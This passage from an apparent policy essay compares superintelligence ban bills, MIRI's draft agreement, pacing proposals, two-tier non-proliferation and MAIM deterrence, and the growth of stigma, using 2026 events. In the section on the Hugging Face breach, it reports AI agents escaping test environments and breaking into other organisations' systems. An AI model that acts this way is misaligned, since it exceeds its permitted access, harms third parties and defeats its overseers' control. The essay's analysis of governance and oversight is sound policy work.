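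The sponsors could reply that a press release does not determine what a statute means, and that a court might apply "automate" only to a system that does the whole job unaided. But a person who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, so Congress ought to define the word before passing the bill. Reason's other complaint, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker, because every ban on possession does this. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids states to keep germ weapons even if they have never made anyone ill.

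If Reason's reading is correct, the American bill would delegitimise systems that leading companies already have, which no other proposal here attempts. It would then work more like the nuclear ban treaty than the early ban on blinding lasers, except that the holders could not refuse to join, because companies can lobby against a national law but must obey it once it passes. However, the bill would bind only people under American law and would rely on diplomacy to reach developers elsewhere.

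### Could the ban ever end?

The signatories of the October 2025 statement want the prohibition on superintelligence to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, but the wording would allow a government to keep it even then. The statement names nobody to judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

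A similar gap weakened the norm against editing the genes of future children, because He Jiankui could decide for himself that the conditions had been met. A legal prohibition would at least move that decision from individual researchers to governments, though some governments might want to conclude that scientists agreed.

MIRI's researchers expect their agreement to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it once alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years. They would also want expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. So they object to building superintelligence now, with current methods, but not to ever building it.

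ControlAI's draft has no conditions for ending the prohibition, although Parliament could repeal it. The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

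A conditional ban sends a weaker moral message than the nuclear ban treaty's "never under any circumstances". But it can win wider support, because people who hope superintelligence will one day cure diseases can still back it.

The British and American texts compared in the table are bills that have not become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the British government considers Sobel's bill the wrong approach.

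| Text | Object | Test for a breach | Equal or unequal duties | Temporary or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None given | Equal | Until there is scientific consensus and public support, or longer |
| MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025) | Developing or deploying superintelligence, large training runs, some research | Computing used, chips outside monitored sites, methods studied | Same limits for all parties, but some have more say in running it, and non-parties lose access to chips | Temporary, possibly for decades |
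| UK bill, in ControlAI's draft (2026) | Developing, deploying or operating AI that could neutralise the authorities, and automated AI research | Intent or recklessness, with gains in listed skills as evidence | Equal within the UK, including for the government | Permanent |
| US bill (2026) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or AI with precursor traits | Traits of the system, and 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Same ban for every developer, but the pause covers only large systems | Ban permanent, pause temporary |

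### Prohibition or pacing?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different approach in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Under this approach, unsupervised or reckless development would be illegitimate, but developers could legitimately build ever more capable AI under supervision and at a pace that others can accept.

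Several bills in Congress work in a similar way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

The two approaches overlap in practice. MIRI's agency would approve medium-sized training runs, and the Sanders–Casar bill would replace its pause with a system of federal approval. The main difference is whether there is anything that no supervisor may approve. Unlike pacing, the British and American ban bills name such a thing. MIRI's draft is in between, because it forbids anyone to build superintelligence for now but expects a supervised project to build it eventually.

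Supporters of pacing can argue that evaluators inside a company examine real systems, while a computing limit is a guess about systems that do not exist. Developers are also more likely to cooperate with inspectors who do not intend to shut them down. Some supporters also hope that more capable AI will help to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues describe this as a key focus of one of Anthropic's research teams.

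Scher and colleagues call this last hope "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might already be out of control. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a developer moving slowly and under observation could still pass the point where it should have stopped. This is their best argument against pacing, and more evaluators would not fully answer it. A licence for release would also not cover models used only internally, and a company might lose control of one of those.

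But MIRI's plan also depends on timing. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that its proposed agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, and that it was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at one leading company, governments have less time than MIRI hoped and might now have to restrict how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

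### One training run under each text

Suppose a company with laboratories in California and London trains a new general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed could do this in about 47 days. The company then uses another 10²⁴ operations on post-training so that the model can run experiments for the company's researchers, who approve each stage in advance. Tests show that the model is also much better than the previous one at breaking into computer networks without human help.

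The October 2025 statement would not clearly condemn this training run. The model is not a superintelligence by most definitions, but if the company has said it aims to build one, a signatory could reasonably call the run part of that effort.

The run breaches MIRI's agreement unless the Executive Council has made an exception. The initial training is twenty times over the limit and the post-training ten times over. Whatever the company said, the other parties would assume it was trying to create superintelligence.

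ControlAI's draft British law would apply if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. The size of the run would not matter. The court would presume a substantial risk because of the improvement in hacking, but the prosecution would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The separate offence of automated research probably would not apply, because people approved each stage. That offence probably would apply if they had approved only the overall project and left the model to plan the rest.

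Under the American bill, the run is illegal during the pause simply because it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. After the pause the company could apply for approval, but a model that can carry out unauthorised cyberattacks or greatly accelerate AI research would still fall under the permanent ban. The company might have to remove those abilities under the new department's supervision, but nobody has shown that developers can do this reliably.

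Under Amodei's approach, the run could be acceptable if evaluators had been present throughout and the company had kept to a pace agreed with the rest of the industry. The evaluators would presumably want to address the hacking results before the model was released.

If the company reduced the initial training to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about as much as gpt-oss-120B took, the American pause would no longer apply. MIRI's agreement would still forbid the run, and the British result would stay the same. If the smaller model turned out to be just as good at hacking, the American ban on precursor traits would still cover it. Under a computing limit, a company can know before training whether a run is allowed, but not whether the model will be dangerous. A test of abilities measures the danger more directly, but the company might discover only after the model was running that it had broken the law.

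## Would an AI non-proliferation agreement entrench the leading states and companies?

An agreement that only stopped new developers from catching up would probably entrench the states and companies that already lead in AI. They would face fewer rivals, and the rest of the world could eventually appear to have accepted their lead. Such an agreement could still reduce danger, because fewer developers would be able to cause a catastrophe. But the risk from the leaders would remain, and only limits on them could lower it.

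No AI non-proliferation agreement exists yet. In 2026 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of AI chips and, for a few weeks, of two AI models. It also opened a dialogue with China, but those talks have led to no restrictions so far.

### Proposals for two tiers

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) adapted the nuclear model to AI and called the result "NPT+". A few great powers would keep the most advanced technology, stop it from spreading, and agree among themselves on norms for using it. They would compensate other countries, for instance by letting them use finished AI systems over the internet.

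They acknowledged that a non-proliferation agreement would be unfair. It would "entrench the divide between great and small powers", and there was probably no way to avoid a stratified world if only some nations had the technology. Their argument for it was that it could actually happen. Powerful states accept rules that protect their lead more readily than rules that limit them, and export controls do not need the consent of the countries they affect. Members would also have less reason to cheat, since a tenth nuclear-armed state would change the balance of power far less than the first did. By contrast, they found no clear case of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also considered verified limits on everyone and a single international monopoly, and thought it too early to choose between the three.

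*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) kept the two tiers but added a check on the upper one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

The non-proliferation part of their strategy targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and their buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were in their recorded locations. The chips could also report their location, and could stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their authorisation. Companies would secure model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against rival superpowers,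 because trying to keep superpowers out could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. Governments would also agree never to allow the publication of weights for a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state raced towards superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would spy on the project and secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. A state that expected this response would not start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that the threat of sabotage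 gives each side leverage to demand inspections of the other.

MAIM would restrain the leaders more than the NPT restrains its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. But only states with strong intelligence services and cyber forces could take part. Kenya, for example, could not credibly threaten a data centre in Virginia, so its safety would depend on how much the superpowers feared each other.

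The scheme may not be stable either. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that each project's security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage it. This may be possible while training takes many thousands of chips in easily found places, but it could become harder. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risk of war under such a regime as high and the risk of harmful "lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium. They rate the lock-in risk higher for an American government project to dominate AI. They rate it as medium even for the worldwide halt they favour, so they do not think a halt would remove the danger of entrenchment. These ratings are only their own judgements.

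### What the United States did in 2026

The American government has relied mainly on chip controls. In November 2026 the best AI chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's most advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. The controls may therefore slow China down while giving it a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

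The two nuclear superpowers worked together to keep the bomb from other states, whereas the United States aims these AI controls chiefly at the second-strongest power, China. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat China inconsistently. They want it to guard its chips as a fellow superpower, but their example of smuggling is a shipment rerouted from Singapore to China.

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced days earlier. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 to comply with US govt directive* reports that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable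 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them.

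The order restricted people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were. It barred a British engineer in Anthropic's own office but not an American the company knew nothing about, and it treated citizens of allied countries no better than citizens of rivals. Controls that strengthen a leading state also do not always strengthen its companies. Under this order, one of the leading companies lost the use of its newest products for almost three weeks.

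### The dialogue with China

In September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. The AI talks accompanied trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House.

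War on the Rocks (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The less specific Chinese account said that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would tell the other.

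The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, before another summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single drone strike might break the first rule but not the second, and nobody can check the agreed wording because, according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

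War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. They are voluntary, have no enforcement or verification, and do not change the balance of AI power, so they do little to secure either country's lead. They may add to the status of that lead, since Bessent presented the talks as a matter for "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". But Brewer argued that approval counts for more when it comes from many states, so an understanding between two leaders is a poor way to persuade other states that the two deserve to lead.

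### Who would object to the lower tier?

In autumn 2026 Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, published an essay by the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. The director warned that the United States could use the language of arms control to "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". The evidence included an American order in October that told federal civilian agencies to remove technology made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order is a weak example, because refusing to use a foreign product does not stop anyone from making it. The chip controls support the warning much better, as does Bessent's argument that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which treats American superiority as a safety measure.

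The essay objects to limits only when they are unequal. It calls for "reciprocal constraints" and suggests starting with incident reports, emergency channels, human control of critical systems, and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. But it also insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. This is the position of a state that already has the technology, and it resembles Britain's claim to a right to its nuclear weapons. If the United States offered China a place in the upper tier, that would address much of the essay's objection but would not address the objections of other countries.

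Governments in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia could object on grounds of economic growth as well as security. AI may affect almost every industry, whereas nuclear power is one of several sources of electricity. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect countries to resist controls if advanced AI needs the same chips as the rest of their economies. They propose guaranteeing these countries the economic benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear technology.

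The suspension in June shows how fragile such a guarantee could be. One order on a Friday evening cut off every customer of two models, and customers abroad had no say in it. A country that rents AI from an American company does not gain the ability to build it, and its payments help the company stay ahead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues can fairly reply that economies of scale have already made small nations dependent on large ones, even without a treaty. But a treaty would also forbid the small nations from catching up.

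Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worry about companies as well as states. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, who disagree with them, these supporters argue that export controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible, and that published models pose no real security threat because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure.

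If that is right, it is a good reason to keep some models private, but it does not address the worry about concentrated power. The ban that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose on publishing expert virologist models would leave most open models unaffected. Chip licences would apply much more widely. They suggest lighter rules for organisations with a strong record of compliance, which established companies are more likely to have than new ones.

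### Are fewer developers safer?

Defenders of a two-tier agreement reply that governments can supervise a few developers more easily than many. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that having few developers makes it easier to identify who broke a rule, and that tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. But they designed NPT+ to spare the leading nations an intrusive inspection system, so it would not itself ensure that the few developers are closely supervised.

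A simple calculation shows how much the number of developers matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that one developer's failure does not make another's any more or less likely. If there are *n* developers and each carries a risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

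1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With ten developers, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65 per cent.

| Number of developers | Each carries a 10% risk | Each carries a 5% risk | Each carries a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Going from ten developers to two cuts the total risk substantially, from 65 to 19 per cent, but even a perfect monopoly leaves a risk of 10 per cent. Ten developers that each carried a 1 per cent risk would together be about as safe as that single developer. Limiting spread reduces the number of developers (down the first column of the table), but only limits on the remaining developers can reduce the risk each one carries (to the right).

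The risk also builds up over time. After five decades, a single developer whose risk stayed constant would have a 41 per cent chance of having caused a catastrophe. Two developers would reach 65 per cent, as much as ten reach in one decade. Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where the world will eventually draw the black ball that means disaster if the incentive to take risks never falls. If the risk halved every decade as developers learned to control their systems, a single developer would reach only about 18 per cent after fifty years. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation might be enough if the danger declines like this.

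Real developers' failures would not be independent, because many developers use similar methods and could all share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, either every developer fails or none does, so the total risk is 10 per cent whether there are ten developers or one, and non-proliferation would not reduce it.

Competition also links the risks. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that states would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, which they call "global Russian roulette". They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Two developers that each feared only the other might race harder than ten would, but each one's risk would have to rise from 10 to about 41 per cent for the two to be as dangerous as the original ten.

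Partial restrictions could make the excluded developers more dangerous. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that a state with less computing power and serious enemies might skip safety work to keep up. If thieves copied a leading developer's model weights, there could also be more developers than the official count. This calculation leaves out the danger that a monopolist could use a system that worked perfectly to dominate everyone else.

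### Rules that would entrench less

Governments could write an agreement that favoured the leaders less, but most of the possible rules would make some country less willing to join.

The most direct answer to the charge of entrenchment is to give every party the same duties. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, sets the same computing limits for all its parties. But equal limits can still favour the leaders, who could keep running the models they had already trained while the limits stopped everyone else from matching them. The main drawback of equal duties is that the leaders may refuse to join, because they would be giving up plans that most other countries do not have and each would worry that the other was cheating. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

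An agreement also doesn't have to name its permitted developers. The NPT permanently closed its upper tier by setting a cutoff date that had already passed, but an AI agreement could license anyone who met a published safety standard. That might attract a country such as India, which objects to permanent ranks. The leaders would lose their assurance that the number of developers would stay small, which matters because a third developer raises the risk from 19 to 27 per cent in the calculation above. They would probably also try to write a standard that only they could afford to meet.

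Obligations with deadlines, like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would give the other countries something to enforce. Leading states might have one year to open their large data centres to inspectors, for instance, and three years to reduce their largest training runs. Deadlines would also make these states more reluctant to sign, particularly if they expected a breakthrough before the date arrived. If a leading state missed a deadline, releasing the other members from their promises would punish it by adding developers, which would endanger everyone. It would be safer to suspend the state's votes, or its purchases of chips and chip-making machines from other members.

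The leaders give up much less by sharing benefits, since they can sell access to their systems. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal guarantees can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race for advanced AI. This would help recruit states to the treaty but would not reduce the risk from the leaders. To make the guarantee reliable, the treaty would also have to stop any government from cutting off access on its own. The United States used that power in June and would probably want to keep it.

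An expiry date might make it easier for both tiers to join, because neither would be accepting its position permanently. The excluded states would also keep the leverage that the NPT's members without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995. But countries would start preparing for the agreement's end well in advance. A government that expected the controls to lapse in ten years would have good reason to start building a chip industry now, and the agreement might expire in the middle of a race.

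Inspecting the leaders first would reverse the order of the NPT, which requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. This is the most promising of these designs because it addresses part of the complaint about unequal treatment and could lower the risk from those who already have the technology. But great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as the IAEA's, and inspections could expose cyberweapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows about them. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they call this speculative.

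Demanding too much could also backfire. Suppose inspections would halve a leader's risk to 5 per cent, but one of the two leaders refuses to join the agreement. If no new developers appear, the total risk still falls from 19 to about 15 per cent, which makes the agreement worthwhile. But if the leader that refused also stops enforcing export controls, and one new developer appears as a result, the total rises to 23 per cent. The inspections would therefore have to leave both leaders willing to police the spread of AI. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China is a small step towards this, but neither government can use the dialogue to check what the other reports.

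## Is building superintelligence becoming stigmatised, and would stigma restrain anyone?

Building superintelligence has become controversial, but it carries little stigma so far. Politicians in several countries want limits on it, most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, and some AI researchers say publicly that it could kill everyone. Yet companies still announce superintelligence as their goal, and investors fund it. If a stigma formed, it would probably affect companies in democracies first, and laws would also be needed to restrain the least careful developers.

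### Who has spoken against it

The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence was signed by people who agree on little else. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the number of signatures later passed 100,000. The range of signatories matters more than the total, because signing takes little effort and a norm that only one party supported would be easy for the other to reject.

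The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure includes people who would accept a system proven safe, so they do not think building one is wrong in itself.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible. Four in five chose the rules, so support was high a year before the incidents of summer 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin quotes a similar figure overall and almost 80 per cent among Republicans. He adds that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2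 per cent think too slowly.

People can support regulating a technology without stigmatising it. Most people want regulators to test medicines, but they do not think less of the chemists who make them. To measure stigma, pollsters could ask whether people would think less of a friend who took a job building superintelligence. They could also ask how many people change their minds when told that China might build it first, since American support for the nuclear ban treaty fell when researchers showed people official criticism of it.

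Some of the strongest warnings come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and, according to Miotti, warned that those developing superintelligence think it might kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In most trades, a belief like Hubinger's would make the work shameful. But Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that cautious developers should be among the leaders, which gives its staff a reason to stay.

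### How the British and American bills fared

Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. Stan reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement.

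The government refused to back the bill, although Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it remained open to narrower measures on national security. In an answer to a peer's question on 28 September, the government repeated that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Regulation at that point cannot stop a company from losing control of a system before anyone uses it, which is the danger the bill addresses.

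The bill was due its second reading on Friday 13 November, listed twelfth among more than 25 private members' bills (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). MPs evidently did not reach it, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. The bill was unlikely to pass anyway, since private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help.

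Burnham's language then became much stronger. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". Burnham called for a "line in the sand" requiring that humans always keep control of AI systems.

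He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this principle. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of these four guardrails is a ban on building a particular kind of system. Lynch's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham on 2 December to lead "a global pause on superintelligent AI", Burnham replied only that ministers would begin the conversation at that month's G20 summit in Miami.

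In the United States, the Sanders–Casar bill is in committee in both chambers of Congress. Democrats won control of both in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". By Wiblin's count, the party will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 more representatives and 11 more senators. The Standard notes that Trump has already signed an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

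Milder measures have also failed. In September, the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's request for unanimous consent to advance a bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can defeat such a request, so we can infer little from the result about how many opposed the idea.

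The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that the mayor announced a veto on 19 November because the city could not readily identify violations and might have to monitor private digital activity. The ordinance's author conceded that it was unenforceable but hoped other cities would act. Many towns, beginning with Manchester, declared themselves nuclear-free in the 1980s on similar reasoning, although they had no power over the missiles.

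### What governments and companies say openly

In September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but wanted governments to go further by licensing developers, making them liable for harm and halting recursive self-improvement.

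Twenty-two countries are about 11 per cent of UN members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. These countries also agreed on a principle that few governments would openly reject, whereas a prohibition would require them to say which systems do not meet it.

The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, both resisted a slowdown. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and at the same assembly he made "super intelligence" the official American term for AI. Governments do not usually label their own policies with words they find shameful. But Vice President J. D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", so the administration does not approve of everything the term could cover.

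Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which gave China a second reason to object.

Companies show even less embarrassment about building superintelligence. In 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, whereas a chemical company would be unlikely to name a division after nerve gas. Microsoft also set up a superintelligence team that year. In April 2025, investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion before it had sold a product. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, two months after Coxon's resignation.

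Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, is one better sign for the campaigners. It proposed a legal speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors, which might include making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this. He called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons: authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. Like American officials explaining why they needed landmines in Korea, he accepts that he has to justify the work, which suggests that the burden of proof has begun to shift.

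### Did the Hugging Face breach change minds?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. Supporters of early bans, who usually have only forecasts to cite, can now cite this incident.

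Other companies then looked for similar failures. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. On 7 September, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported the summer's incidents to Parliament, describing agents that had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

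Narayan's statements show how far official opinion moved. In December 2025 he told Parliament there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, when an interviewer asked about human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it".

Yet he proposed that Britain build more AI itself, "shaped by our values". The breach seems to have made officials more afraid of losing control without persuading them that anyone should stop. An opinion article, The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they treat a technology as a security problem. But governments also acquire weapons for security reasons, so treating AI as a security problem could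 just as easily lead them to fund it as to forbid it.

The movement for a ban also predates the breach. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026, and Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records that the peer who opened the debate thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. ControlAI also drafted Sobel's bill and published the September letter to Burnham, so the debate, the bill and the letter are less independent than they look. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers won over only five to ten parliamentarians, and that the emails do not explain most of the group's support. The landmine campaign also began with a few organisations, but governments were soon drafting the treaty themselves.

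The breach did little to create a shared experience of harm. It damaged a technology company and reportedly hurt nobody, whereas a landmine victim can show a parliament what a mine does. One London politician complained to Fortune about having to scroll a long way down the news to find it. The breach also involved existing models, so people could conclude that laboratories need better test environments, not that superintelligence is unacceptable. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay followed in September, within weeks of each other, so the effect of the breach alone cannot be isolated.

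### How stigma could reach a developer

Stigma is most likely to restrain developers through recruitment, since few people can do frontier research and many of them could find other well-paid work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon still got its system because other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

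A law could make such pressure last longer. According to HK01, the Sanders–Casar bill would bar employees who broke it from the industry for ten years, even if they had no decision-making power. A young researcher who might ignore a friend's disapproval would think hard about losing a career.

Investors can put pressure on AI developers because training is so expensive that developers need outside funding. If an AI company lists on a stock exchange, pension fund members will question whether their funds should hold its shares. But index funds may buy the shares automatically, and millions of savers will then have an interest in the company's success. Investors returned to nuclear weapons makers when arms shares rose, and AI companies can offer much larger profits.

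Insurers can discourage a technology without disapproving of it, by refusing to cover risks they cannot price. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. But a government that wants the technology can get around this. When insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations in the 1950s, Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money.

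Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer. The American government has done this to a rival's company by ordering federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, but it wants its own companies to lead. Allies have some leverage over those companies. A Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American protection, and neither has used its leverage to restrain American AI. Britain appears to have even less influence, since Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute for testing before its release, according to Mondaq.

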